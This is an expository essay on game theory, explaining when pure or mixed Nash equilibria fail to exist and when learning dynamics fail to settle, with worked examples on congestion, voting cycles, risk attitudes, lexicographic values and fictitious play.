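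The most general of these results concerns affine delays, which rise by the same amount with every user. A pure equilibrium then exists however much the players differ in altruism, and even if they use several resources each. To see why, suppose that the delay on a road is *a* times the number of users. A driver who joins *n* others has a delay of *a*(*n* + 1) and adds *a* to the delay of each of the others. If her weight on their delays is *w*, joining costs her

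*a*(*n* + 1) + *wan* = *a*[(1 + *w*)*n* + 1]

Rescaling a player's utilities doesn't change her best responses, so we can divide by 1 + *w*, which gives *an* + *a*/(1 + *w*). The part that depends on other people, *an*, is the same for every driver. The rest is a fixed personal term for using the road, and a potential function can include a separate term for each driver. With delays of 4, 8, 12 and 16, for example, the altruist would stay at the even split, because switching would raise the total delay from 32 to 40.

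Hoefer and Skopalik consider only weights from 0 to 1, but the same calculation works for mild spite. It fails if *w* is below −1, because dividing by a negative number reverses the driver's preferences. Suppose that two roads each have a delay of one minute per user, and that a selfish driver shares them with a spiteful one whose *w* is −2. The selfish driver wants a road to himself, but the spiteful one wants to share, because sharing delays each of them by a minute and he counts his rival's lost minute as a gain of two. Like the individualist and the conformist, they have no pure equilibrium.

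When delays are not affine, it can be hard to determine whether a pure equilibrium exists. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that this problem is NP-hard for players who choose routes through a network, even if every player is either wholly selfish or wholly altruistic and the delays are convex. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every large case. The problem is also NP-hard when each player uses a single resource, if the delays are not convex and players have different resources to choose from.

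The proof for single resources turns a logical puzzle into a game that contains the four drivers. The altruist can now also take a third road, and if she does, the selfish drivers can reach a point where none of them wants to switch. She will take it only if certain other players leave it empty, and they can all do so in equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution. Anyone who could tell whether the game has a pure equilibrium could therefore solve the puzzle. When all players choose one resource from the same set, Hoefer and Skopalik give a fast method for determining whether a pure equilibrium exists.

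### Caring about friends

The altruist cares equally about all the other drivers, but most people care more about their friends. *Social Context Games* (Ashlagi, Krysta and Tennenholtz, 2008) represents this by adding a network and a rule to an ordinary game. The network shows who is connected to whom, and the rule calculates each player's utility from the payoffs of the people in their neighbourhood, for example by adding the payoffs up or ranking them.

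Pure equilibria can disappear even when all the friendships are mutual. *Social Context in Potential Games*, by Hoefer and Skopalik, gives an example with four drivers and two roads. Two of the drivers are each fixed to a different road, while Dan and Eve can each choose either one. Eve is friends with everybody, the others are friends only with Eve, and each driver minds a friend's delay as much as their own. The delay on a road is 4 with one user, 8 with two and 9 with three.

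Eve behaves like the altruist, since she counts everyone's delay. If she and Dan are on different roads, she moves to his and lowers the total delay from 32 to 31. Dan then counts his own delay of 9 plus Eve's 9, for a sum of 18. If he leaves, they each have a delay of 8, for a sum of 16, so he leaves and Eve follows him again. Dan's concern for Eve gives him another reason to leave, because doing so shortens her journey too.

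Affine delays again prevent the problem, provided that the players' concern for each other is symmetric. In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) lets players put a different weight on each other player's delay, with the weight on their own delay set to 1. He shows that a potential function exists if Ann's weight on Bob's delay equals Bob's weight on Ann's, and likewise for every other pair, and if nobody puts more weight on another player's delay than on their own.

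Symmetry matters because the potential can include only one term for the concern between each pair of people on the same road. If Ann joins Bob on a road where each user adds *a* minutes to everyone's travel time, her concern for him adds γ*a* to the delay she counts, where γ is her weight on his delay. The same term has to represent Ann's concern when she moves and Bob's when he moves, so their weights must be equal.

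Bilò constructed a three-player game without a pure equilibrium for each condition. The weights are not symmetric in the first game, while in the second they are symmetric but one player puts no weight on her own delay. The limit on the size of the weights seems less important than symmetry, because Hoefer and Skopalik's potential works for any symmetric weights, including negative ones and those above 1, as long as each player puts a weight of 1 on her own delay. Bilò also found that symmetry isn't needed if each player cares equally about all the others. A potential then exists even if the weights differ between players, such as 0.2 for Ann and 0.9 for Bob.

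These guarantees can't extend much further. Hoefer and Skopalik proved that only games equivalent to congestion games with affine delays have a potential function under every possible pattern of mutual friendship. Other games may still have a pure equilibrium under a particular pattern.

### Caring about rank

People who compete for position may accept a loss to stay ahead, or do something whose only benefit is to hold a rival back. In *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities*, Lavie and Tamir (2025) study a game in which job owners choose machines to run their jobs. Each owner cares first about finishing ahead of the others and only then about finishing early.

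Their simplest example has two jobs of equal length and two identical machines. We can picture it as a club with two service desks, where a member and a guest each need an hour and both desks serve members first. If they go to the same desk, the guest finishes second and would rather use the other desk, where he would tie for first place. If they go to different desks, the member would rather join the guest, because she would still finish after an hour but he would have to wait for her. One of them always wants to move, so there is no pure equilibrium. If they cared only about their own waiting time, any arrangement with one person at each desk would be an equilibrium.

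The member and the guest both want to finish first. The problem comes from this shared desire, which they can't both satisfy, and from a rule that lets one of them push in front of the other, rather than from a difference in values. If one desk served members first and the other served guests first, each could use the desk that favoured them, and neither would gain by moving. Lavie and Tamir prove that two identical machines with opposite priority orders always have a pure equilibrium, whatever the number and lengths of the jobs.

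Concern for rank can also make people choose to wait longer. Suppose three customers need 1, 3 and 1 hours of service, and each of two desks serves its customers in that order. The first and third customers are at one desk and finish after 1 and 2 hours. The second is alone at the other desk and finishes last, after 3 hours. If he joins them, he finishes after 4 hours but moves up to second place, because the third customer is now served after him and finishes after 5 hours.

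Lavie and Tamir show that when every desk uses the same order of priority and all customers take equally long, a pure equilibrium exists only if there are two desks and an odd number of customers. With three customers, the first can share a desk with the third while the second uses the other desk. If the first switches desks to get ahead of the second, the third moves up and ties with her instead, so she gains nothing. In general, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even if every customer takes either one hour or two.

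### Two candidates and three voters

Differences in values can also remove a pure equilibrium when the people who hold them are not the players. Suppose two candidates each promise to spend a budget surplus on one thing, and care only about winning. Three voters rank the possibilities as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1** | Hospitals | Schools | Roads |
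| **Voter 2** | Schools | Roads | Hospitals |
| **Voter 3** | Roads | Hospitals | Schools |

The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Hospitals beat schools by two votes to one, schools beat roads, and roads beat hospitals. If the two candidates make different promises, the loser can win by switching to whatever beats the winner's promise. If they make the same promise and tie, either can win by switching to whatever beats it. So no pair of promises is an equilibrium in pure strategies.

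According to *Electoral competition* (Osborne, 2025), two such candidates are in a pure equilibrium only if both choose a Condorcet winner, which is a position that no other position beats in a majority vote. One exists if the voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the positions lie along a line, such as from low taxes to high, and each voter likes a position less the further it lies to either side of their favourite. A pure equilibrium can therefore exist even when voters disagree strongly about taxes. When policies differ in several respects at once, there is usually no Condorcet winner.

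The candidates still have a mixed equilibrium, in which each candidate chooses among the three promises with probability 1/3 each. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) restates a theorem that, for any number of platforms, the game has exactly one equilibrium if no two platforms tie in a majority vote. That equilibrium is pure only if one platform beats all the others.

Politicians rarely seem to choose their platforms at random, so this model may leave out something that stabilizes their choices, possibly their uncertainty about how people will vote. *Computing Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria in a Two-Party Policy Competition* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a party's chance of winning rises gradually with the total benefit its policy offers voters compared with its rival's, and that parties care about their own supporters' welfare. The paper proves that a pure equilibrium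 then exists, even when policies differ in several respects.

Parties may also look ahead. In *Downsian competition in the absence of a Condorcet winner*, two parties take turns choosing platforms and can see each other's choices. A party gains nothing by switching to a winning platform, because its rival would switch in reply. If changing platforms carries any penalty, however small, both parties adopt the incumbent's initial platform and keep it. If there is also a slight chance of a small mistake, the incumbent does best to choose a platform that is a local equilibrium, meaning that no slightly different platform would beat it.

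## When is there no equilibrium even if players may randomise?

The drivers, customers and candidates who have no pure equilibrium all have a mixed one, because Nash's theorem covers every finite game. But the theorem assumes that players value a gamble at the average utility of its results. If they value gambles in some other way, or put their own values in a strict order of priority, a finite game may have no equilibrium of any kind. If players have infinitely many actions and a small change in action can make utility jump, there may be no equilibrium even when they do average their utilities.

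### Disliking risk and disliking coin tosses

Ordinary risk aversion causes no problem. Someone whose utility is the square root of her money still values every gamble at an average of fixed numbers. Some formulas look different and amount to the same thing. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding Equilibria*, study players who value an uncertain payoff *X* at

−(1/ρ) ln E[e^(−ρ*X*)]

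where E stands for the average and ρ is positive for a risk-averse player. This "entropic risk measure" ranks gambles exactly as the average of the utility −e^(−ρ*x*) does, so Nash's theorem still applies to finite games.

A player who follows the "mean minus variance" rule from investment theory values a gamble at its mean minus its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. This value is not an average of utilities. An even chance of 2 or 0 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, so she values it at 0, the same as getting nothing. Now suppose she tosses a coin to decide between the gamble and nothing. She has a 1/4 chance of getting 2, which has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so she values the toss at −0.25. She is indifferent between the two options but dislikes choosing between them at random.

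In general, suppose two gambles have values *V*₁ and *V*₂ and means *m*₁ and *m*₂. Choosing the first with probability *p* is then worth

*pV*₁ + (1 − *p*)*V*₂ − *p*(1 − *p*)(*m*₁ − *m*₂)²

The last term is the extra variance from not knowing which gamble she will get. This term is absent for a player who averages utilities. Its absence follows from the independence axiom, which requires that anyone who likes A at least as much as B also likes a gamble between A and C at least as much as the same gamble with B in place of A.

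### Crawford's game

Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, showed that a very small game can have no equilibrium when this axiom fails. Row gets 1 from Column if they play up and left, and a different amount *r* if they play down and right. With *r* = 2 the money payoffs are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

If both players cared only about their average winnings, Row would play up with probability 2/3 and Column would play right with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that Row follows mean minus variance, while Column still cares only about the average. If Column plays right with probability *q*, Row's two actions are worth

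- up: (1 − *q*) − *q*(1 − *q*) = (1 − *q*)²
- down: 2*q* − 4*q*(1 − *q*) = 4*q*² − 2*q*

These are equal when 3*q*² = 1, so *q* ≈ 0.577. Each action is then worth about 0.179 to Row. Their means are far apart, at 0.42 and 1.15, so an even mixture adds 0.134 to the variance and is worth only about 0.045. Row therefore plays up or down, but never a mixture. The same holds for every other *q*. (At *q* = 1/3 the means are equal and mixing adds no variance, but up is then worth 0.44 and down −0.22.)

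Since Row never mixes, Column always responds to a definite action. If Row plays up, Column plays right. Row then prefers down, Column switches to left, and Row goes back to up. So no pair of strategies, pure or mixed, is an equilibrium.

A player who maximises mean minus variance would refuse a free lottery ticket with an even chance of paying 4 or 0, because the rule values it at −2. Crawford's argument does not depend on this oddity. He assumed that both players prefer any change that moves probability from smaller to larger sums of money, and that at least one of them strictly dislikes mixing.

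In an experiment by Coombs and Huang, which Crawford cites, people ranked two lotteries and a random mixture of them. About 45% of the rankings violated expected utility. Of these, 59% were consistent with liking mixtures and 41% with disliking them. Liking mixtures doesn't threaten the equilibrium, because the set of best responses is still convex, as Nash's proof requires. Only people who dislike mixtures put the equilibrium at risk, and they seem to be a sizeable minority.

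The game does have an equilibrium if *r* = 1. When Column plays left and right equally often, Row has a 50% chance of winning 1 whatever she does, so tossing a coin doesn't change her prospects. The coat game has the same feature, and its coin-tossing equilibrium would survive if the conformist followed mean minus variance, but it would no longer be robust. When the conformist's utility from matching in blue rose from 1 to 1.2, the equilibrium moved slightly. Under mean minus variance, the same change removes the equilibrium, because blue and red no longer offer the same prospects at any *q*, and the conformist is no longer willing to toss the coin.

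### How often equilibria disappear

Fiat and Papadimitriou (2010), in *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers*, compared six ways of valuing a gamble:

| A player values a gamble at | Does every finite game have an equilibrium? |
|---|---|
| Its mean | Yes |
| Its mean plus its variance | Yes |
| The chance of getting more than a set amount | Yes |
| Its mean minus its variance | No |
| The amount she gets with at least 95% probability | No |
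| The average of its best and worst possible results | No |

An equilibrium always exists if each valuation is continuous and concave in the player's own probabilities, meaning that a mixture is worth at least the weighted average of its parts' values. Fiat and Papadimitriou's proof resembles Nash's second one. Each player moves to the strategy whose value minus its squared distance from the current strategy is highest. Concavity ensures that this strategy is unique and changes continuously, so Brouwer's theorem gives a fixed point.

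Gamblers who enjoy variance always have an equilibrium, while cautious players may not, because mixing adds variance and those who enjoy variance are happy to mix. The patient in Fiat and Papadimitriou's third example, who wants only to win enough for an operation, is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility, with a utility of 1 if he can pay and 0 if he can't.

Games often have no equilibrium when players dislike mixing. A valuation is strictly convex if a random choice between two different gambles is always worth less than the average of their values. Fiat and Papadimitriou proved that almost no game between players with such valuations has a mixed equilibrium. This holds whenever all of a player's payoffs are different, which a tiny random error in each number would ensure. Only pure equilibria are left, and many games have none. An ε-equilibrium may not help much either. Fiat and Papadimitriou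 note that in versions of Crawford's game, ε would have to be about 10% of the total value.

Mavronicolas and Monien (2015), in *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations*, found two problems with this work. One is that mean minus variance, the main example, is not strictly convex by Fiat and Papadimitriou's definition. An even chance of 2 or 0 has the same mean and variance as a one-in-five chance of 3 with 0.5 otherwise. The gambles differ, but a mixture of them is no worse than either, because their means are equal. Mixed equilibria are still rare under mean minus variance, but this follows from a different proof that Mavronicolas and Monien cite.

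The other problem is that it is hard to tell whether a game has an equilibrium. Fiat and Papadimitriou stated that this is NP-complete for two players who follow mean minus variance, but they later acknowledged gaps in their proof. Mavronicolas and Monien gave a new proof that the problem is NP-hard, both for two players and for many players with two strategies each. Their two-player proof builds Crawford's game into a larger game, much as Hoefer and Skopalik did with the four drivers. The players can avoid playing Crawford's game only if a logical puzzle has a solution.

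A mediator can sometimes help by privately recommending an action to each player. If nobody gains by ignoring the advice, the result is a correlated equilibrium. Mavronicolas and Monien report that one always exists under mean minus variance. One need not exist under the sixth valuation, the average of the best and worst results, and Crawford's game is again the counterexample.

Taking turns can also allow an equilibrium to exist. An extreme pessimist values a gamble at its worst possible result, and two extreme pessimists have no equilibrium in Crawford's game. Brice and colleagues proved that extreme pessimists and optimists have an equilibrium in games where players take turns to move a token around a network, as long as no reward is negative. Adding 2 to all of Column's payoffs in Crawford's game would remove the negative rewards without changing anyone's choices, so the difference must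 come from taking turns.

### Who is uncertain about Row's choice?

In Crawford's game, a mixed strategy is a problem for Row because it leaves her uncertain about her own action. Crawford thought it odd to require this of her, since even if Column is unsure what Row will do, Row can simply decide.

He therefore proposed an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which the probabilities describe what each player expects the other to do, and each must expect the other to play only best responses. With *r* = 2, Column thinks that Row will play up with probability 2/3, which leaves Column indifferent between left and right. Row thinks that Column will play right with probability 0.577, which leaves her indifferent between up and down. Row then plays up or down without randomising.

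Crawford proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in beliefs if preferences are continuous. The proof replaces each player's preferences with slightly different ones under which the player does not object to mixing, and then applies Debreu's theorem. If players do not object to mixing under their original preferences, an equilibrium in beliefs is a Nash equilibrium. An earlier account described what players must know about each other for an equilibrium in beliefs to hold. *Epistemic conditions for equilibrium in beliefs without independence* (1996) extends that account to a large class of preferences outside expected utility.

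In *Fictitious Play When Agents Are Not Expected-Utility Maximizers*, Liang, Mohammadi and Zhang (2026) get a similar result by scoring each pure action separately. They define a mixed strategy as a best response if every action in it is a best response. Row's own randomising then adds no variance, because only Column's choice counts as a risk. They prove that an equilibrium exists whenever valuations are continuous and one of the two players has only two actions. Kakutani's theorem extends this result to any finite game, because their definition makes the set of best responses convex.

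Both proposals restore existence by changing what an equilibrium is. In a Nash equilibrium, no player wants to change strategy. But if Row played up with probability 2/3 and judged her prospects as a whole, she would value them at only 0.060, so she would rather pick either action for certain and get 0.179. The 2/3 must therefore be something other than her plan, such as Column's belief about what she will do or the share of people in Row's position who play up. This means the equilibrium does not predict what any particular Row will do. If the same two people meet repeatedly and Row always plays up, it is hard to see why Column would keep believing that she does so with probability 2/3.

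Whether the coin toss bothers Row may depend on how she pictures it. If she imagines the coin landing first, she faces a gamble worth 0.179 whichever way it lands, so she has no reason to mind. If she thinks of her coin and Column's choice as one big gamble, she does mind. Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) showed in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that the existence of an equilibrium can depend on whether players picture themselves as moving first or second.

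### Values in strict order

Some people won't give up any of one value for any amount of another. A person may put honesty before money, and let money decide only between equally honest options. Such priorities are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order. The customers who cared first about their rank in the queue and only then about their waiting time had such priorities.

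Peter Fishburn showed in 1972 that players with lexicographic priorities may have no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. A small change to the coat game gives an example. Suppose the conformist cares first about the probability of matching, and prefers blue only if both colours give the same probability. If the individualist is more likely to wear blue, the conformist wears blue, and the individualist then wants to wear red for certain. If the individualist is more likely to wear red, the same argument applies with the colours swapped. If the individualist wears each colour with probability 1/2, both colours are equally likely to match, so the conformist wears blue for certain. The individualist then wants to wear red for certain, so this case is not an equilibrium either.

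The proof of Nash's theorem fails here because a best response can stop being best in the limit. Red is the conformist's best response when the individualist wears blue with probability 0.49, 0.499 or 0.4999, but not when it is 1/2.

There would be an equilibrium if the conformist were willing to accept even a slightly lower chance of matching in order to wear blue. For example, if wearing blue gave him an extra utility of 0.01, he would be indifferent between the colours when the individualist wears blue with probability 0.4975. The lack of an equilibrium is also a mild problem in practice. If both players toss fair coins, neither can improve their chance of getting what they care about most, and the conformist's only loss is that he doesn't always wear blue, his favourite colour.

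### Averaging first and scoring afterwards

Other people do trade their values against each other, but over the long run. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commuter who wants her journeys to be both fast and comfortable, and whose utility is speed times comfort. One day she gets 0 for speed and 2 for comfort, and the next day 2 and 0. Both days are worth 0 if she scores them separately, but if she averages them first, she has 1 of each, which is worth 1.

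If players score each outcome separately and then average the scores, the game is an ordinary finite one and Nash's theorem applies. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games*, proved that there may be no equilibrium if players average the outcomes first and then score the average. In a game like their simplest example, two members of a club each spend two hours a week on either its music or its sport. Both care about the long-run average hours for music, *M*, and for sport, *S*. The specialist wants the club to concentrate on one activity and has utility *M*² + *S*². The balancer wants an even split and has utility *MS*.

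One player always wants to change, even though both may mix sport and music in any proportions. The balancer can always get an even split by offsetting what the specialist does, which is worth 4 to the balancer and 8 to the specialist, but the specialist can always upset that split. If the balancer always does sport, the specialist does sport too, and gets 16 while the balancer gets nothing. If the balancer alternates, the specialist can do music every week, which gives averages of 3 for music and 1 for sport and a utility of 10 for the specialist. The balancer would then rather do only sport.

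If they scored each week separately, they would be in the same position as the conformist and the individualist, and both would toss a coin every week. Alternatively, the specialist could toss a coin once and then do the same thing every week, while the balancer alternates. If each of them averages utility over the two possible results of that toss, neither can gain by changing plan in advance, but the balancer would soon notice how the coin had landed.

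Ropke and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists if every player's utility is continuous and quasiconcave, meaning that an average of two results is never worse than the worse of them. The balancer's utility meets these conditions, but the specialist's does not. Even a game between players with the same tastes can have no equilibrium, and Ropke and colleagues give an example in which both players have the specialist's utility function.

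A player who values balance can strictly prefer to randomise. In another of their examples, two residents share a small gym. An amateur scores each visit separately and always prefers the treadmill. An athlete cares about average fitness multiplied by average strength. When the amateur runs, the athlete gets 4 for fitness and 1 for strength by running, or 1 for fitness and 4 for strength by lifting weights. Doing only one of them is worth 4, but doing each half the time gives an average of 2.5 for both, which is worth 6.25. Any other proportion is worse, so each player would lose by deviating. This is a strict equilibrium in which one player mixes, which is impossible when players average their utilities.

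### Prizes for being just ahead

Sharp changes in utility from one outcome to the next can prevent an equilibrium when players have infinitely many actions, though not in a finite game. Someone who wants to hand in an essay as late as possible, but before midnight, has no best time to do so, because there is always a later moment before midnight. Randomising doesn't help. The problem is small, since handing it in a second before midnight is nearly as good as any later time before the deadline.

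Competition for rank creates jumps of this kind. Suppose two neighbours each spend between £0 and £10 on their gardens, and having the better garden is worth £5. If they spend the same amount, each gets half of that value. They have no pure equilibrium. If one spends more, that neighbour would rather spend slightly less and still be ahead. If they spend the same amount, one of them would rather spend a penny more or nothing at all.

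The game has an equilibrium if the neighbours randomise. If one neighbour picks an amount between £0 and £5, with every amount equally likely, then spending *x* gives the other an *x*/5 chance of winning £5. The expected winnings are exactly *x*, the same as the amount spent, so every amount up to £5 is equally good and both neighbours can randomise in this way. Ties have probability zero, so the jump no longer matters.

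An equilibrium also exists if one neighbour cares more than the other. If winning is worth £5 to one and £3 to the other, the keener neighbour spends a random amount between £0 and £3. The other spends nothing with probability 2/5 and otherwise also spends a random amount between £0 and £3. The keener neighbour gains £2 on average, and the other gains nothing.

In 1986, Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin gave general conditions under which an equilibrium exists if players may randomise. Utilities may jump only in special cases, such as ties. At those points, the players' total utility must not be lower than it is just beside them, so that what one player suddenly loses another gains. Each player must also be able to change their action slightly, in at least one direction, without a sudden loss. The condition on the total only has to hold for some choice of units for each player's utility, so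 it doesn't require a common scale. Multiplying the second neighbour's utility by 5/3, for example, makes winning worth 5 to both, so the total no longer jumps when the prize changes hands.

In 1999, Philip Reny replaced such conditions with a more general one, called better-reply security. Roughly, whenever the players are not in equilibrium, at least one player must have a strategy that would make that player better off even if the others changed theirs slightly. To show that a mixed equilibrium exists, one applies the condition to mixed strategies.

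In 1957, Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe found a game that has no equilibrium even if players may randomise. Ann and Bob each choose a number from 0 to 1. Bob wins £1 from Ann if his number is higher than hers by less than a half. Ann wins £1 from Bob if his number is lower than hers, or higher by more than a half. No money changes hands if the numbers are equal or if Bob's is higher by exactly a half.

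Ann can guarantee herself an average of at least 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probability, and no strategy guarantees her more. Bob can hold her average down to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and no strategy holds it lower. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium requires these two numbers to be equal. Here they differ by 2/21, so whatever the players do, one of them can gain about £0.05 by changing strategy. Unlike the late essay, this game therefore has no ε-equilibrium when ε is small.

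The game fails Dasgupta and Maskin's last condition at the top of the range. If Ann chooses 1, Bob can avoid a loss by also choosing 1, but he loses £1 if he chooses even slightly less, and he can't go higher. If they had to choose whole hundredths, the game would be finite and Nash's theorem would guarantee a mixed equilibrium.

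## When does an equilibrium exist but play fail to settle on it?

Even where an equilibrium exists, Nash's theorem does not explain how players would reach it. To calculate the equilibrium in advance, they would need to know one another's utilities. More often, players start with some strategy, watch what the others do, and adjust. Whether this leads to an equilibrium depends on the game and on how they adjust.

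### Three adjustment rules

In best-response adjustment, players take turns switching to whichever action is best given the others' current actions. The conformist and the individualist never stop switching under this rule, and the three colleagues choosing rooms may never stop either.

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, both players choose in every round, each responding to the other's whole record of choices. A player who has seen the other wear blue in 60 of 100 rounds acts as if the chance of blue were 60%. In the coat game, the share of rounds in which each player wears blue approaches one half. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the shares approach an equilibrium in every two-player game with directly opposed interests.

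The choices themselves follow a predictable pattern, though, unlike coin tosses. If each player starts with a slight hunch that the other prefers blue, they spend one round with only the conformist in blue, two with both in red, three with only the individualist in blue, four with both in blue, five with only the conformist in blue, and so on. After 5,050 rounds, each has worn blue within about one percentage point of half the time, but the latest combination has lasted 100 rounds. The player who failed in all 100 could have done much better by noticing the pattern.

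The third rule, replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary biology. An action's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. The same equations can describe one person who gradually chooses the action with the higher payoff more often. With two actions, the probability *p* of wearing blue changes at the rate *p*(1 − *p*) times blue's payoff advantage over red.

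In the coat game, the conformist wears blue with probability *p* and the individualist with probability *q*. Blue's advantage is 4*q* − 2 for the conformist and 2 − 4*p* for the individualist, so

- d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(4*q* − 2)
- d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(2 − 4*p*)

Now consider the product *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*). Its proportional rate of change is

(1 − 2*p*)(4*q* − 2) + (1 − 2*q*)(2 − 4*p*) = 0

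so it stays constant. The product is 1/16 at the equilibrium and smaller everywhere else, which means that play starting anywhere else can never reach the equilibrium. If it starts at *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, the product is 0.0525, and both probabilities swing between 0.3 and 0.7 for ever. Their averages over each lap are exactly one half, so anyone who looked only at averages would think that the players had settled.

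This circling is delicate. If the players adjust in separate steps instead of continuously, each step overshoots a little and they spiral outwards.

### Strict and mixed equilibria

At a strict equilibrium of a finite game, each player's action beats the alternatives by some margin, so it remains the best choice when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Any rule that favours better actions therefore leads play back to the equilibrium from nearby.

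At a mixed equilibrium, players are indifferent between the actions they use, so a player has no incentive to correct a drift in their own probabilities. The drift only changes the other player's incentives. Suppose two players have two actions each, and their probabilities are small distances *a* and *b* from equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, *a* changes at a rate *kb* and *b* at a rate *ma*, where *k* and *m* depend on the utilities. If *k* and *m* have opposite signs, as in the coat game, play cycles around the equilibrium. If they have the same sign, as when two conformists both toss coins, the distances typically grow until the players settle on a colour. The equilibrium doesn't attract all nearby play in either case. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) notes that a large family of learning rules fails to make mixed equilibria attract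 nearby play in effectively all finite games.

When players choose from a continuous range, their best responses can lead them away from even a strict equilibrium. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) gives an example in which two players each choose a number. The first does best by choosing 1.5 times the second's number, and the second does best by choosing the negative of the first's. The only equilibrium is for both to choose zero, and it is strict. But if the second player starts at 1 and the players take turns best-responding, the first goes to 1.5, the second to −1.5, the first to −2.25, and so on. If both instead move gradually in whichever direction raises their own utility, they converge to zero.

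### Shapley's cycle

Under fictitious play, the long-run shares in the coat game match the equilibrium. In 1963 Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions for each player where even the shares never settle. Suppose the coats come in blue, red and green. The conformist still wants to match, while the other guest, a trendsetter, wants to wear red when the conformist wears blue, green when he wears red, and blue when he wears green. Each guest gets 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. In the only equilibrium, both choose each colour with probability 1/3.

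Under fictitious play, the trendsetter moves to red while the conformist is in blue. Red eventually becomes the most common colour in her record, so the conformist follows. Once red is also the most common colour in his record, she moves to green, and the pattern repeats through all the colours. Each run of a colour has to outweigh a longer history than the one before, so the runs get longer. Eventually each run is about 47% longer than the last, and a full circuit takes almost ten times as many rounds as the previous circuit. Each colour's share of a player's record keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

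Both players do better during the chase than they would in equilibrium, so neither has an obvious reason to want it to end. One of them succeeds at every stage, and each player's overall success rate stays between about 41% and 59%, compared with 33% in equilibrium.

Ulrich Berger proved in 2005 that fictitious play settles on an equilibrium if one player has only two actions, there are no awkward ties, and both players judge actions by their average utility. Liang and colleagues found a counterexample when one player judges actions differently. That player chooses between two actions and is risk-averse, valuing each action at the average of its worst results (conditional value at risk). The other player chooses among three actions and cares only about the mean. Liang and colleagues define equilibrium by scoring each action separately, and one exists in this game, but a continuous version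 of fictitious play can go round a closed loop of eight straight segments, with the total time played quadrupling on each lap.

The loop depends on how often the cautious player changes her preferred action. While her opponent repeats one action, her belief about him moves in a straight line. A player who averages utilities would change her preferred action at most once along that line, but the cautious player changes hers three times. These reversals make her opponent change his action too, and eventually both return to where they started. If only the player with three actions is risk-averse, fictitious play still converges under fairly mild conditions. With two actions each, it converges even if both players are risk-averse, as long as their preferences reverse only finitely many times as beliefs change.

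### Not knowing what the others want

In 2003 Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that such failures affect a whole class of adjustment rules. Under an "uncoupled" rule, a player's adjustment may depend on her own utilities and on how everyone is behaving, but not on the other players' utilities. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule based on current behaviour leads to equilibrium in every game, even if every game considered has only one equilibrium.

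Three party guests choosing between two colors to wear can illustrate the proof. Ann wants to match Bob, Bob wants to match Carol, and Carol wants to differ from Ann. In the only equilibrium, each guest picks a color by tossing a coin. Suppose Bob happens to wear blue with probability 1/2. Ann is then indifferent between the colors, so whatever she is doing is a best response. For all she knows, Bob and Carol have slightly different utilities that make the current situation an equilibrium, in which case a successful rule for adjusting her play must leave her behavior unchanged. Since her rule can't depend on their utilities, it must also leave her behavior unchanged in the actual game.

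Close to the equilibrium, then, Ann's movement depends only on how far Bob is from 1/2. In the same way, Bob's depends only on Carol, and Carol's only on Ann. If *a*, *b* and *c* are their distances from 1/2, then approximately

- d*a*/d*t* = *kb*
- d*b*/d*t* = *mc*
- d*c*/d*t* = *na*

The solutions grow or shrink like e^(λ*t*), where λ³ = *kmn*. Whether *kmn* is positive or negative, at least one of its three cube roots has a positive real part, so some small disturbances grow. (Hart and Mas-Colell's conditions exclude the borderline case in which *kmn* is zero.)

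The theorem matters most when people have different values and don't know each other's. If all three guests had the same utility function, any change that helped one guest would help them all, so they could move towards an equilibrium without knowing that they agreed. If they had different values but knew each other's, they could calculate the equilibrium and play it. When they have different values and don't know each other's, Ann can't tell whether the others will change their choices, and no smooth rule can make up for the missing information in every game.

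### Searching at random

Players can get around the theorem by sometimes acting at random. In regret testing, which Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed in 2006, each player uses one mixed strategy for a long time but occasionally tries other actions. If some action would have done noticeably better, the player picks a new mixed strategy at random, and otherwise usually keeps the current one. As a result, with suitable settings, two players spend nearly all their time close to an equilibrium, and each needs to know only their own payoffs.

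Blind search is slow, however. If each player must choose a probability within 0.05 of one half, a random guess succeeds one time in ten. Two players succeed together one time in a hundred, and ten players one time in ten billion. Players may also leave an equilibrium after finding it, because a run of bad luck can look like a reason for regret.

Pure equilibria are easier to find. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule under which each player either switches to a best response or repeats their last action, with fixed probabilities, in every round. Hart and Mas-Colell had shown that no uncoupled rule that uses only the previous round and never changes over time can find a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. The 2026 paper proves that games in which its rule can fail are rare when there are many players with few actions each.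 Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the fraction of such games shrinks exponentially as players are added.

It works for the same reason random moves worked for the three colleagues. In almost all these games, some chain of best responses leads from any starting point to a pure equilibrium. Almost all of them also contain best-response cycles, so a fixed order of moves could trap the players in one. The result does not establish how long the search takes, and it does not help in games with no pure equilibrium, such as the coat game.

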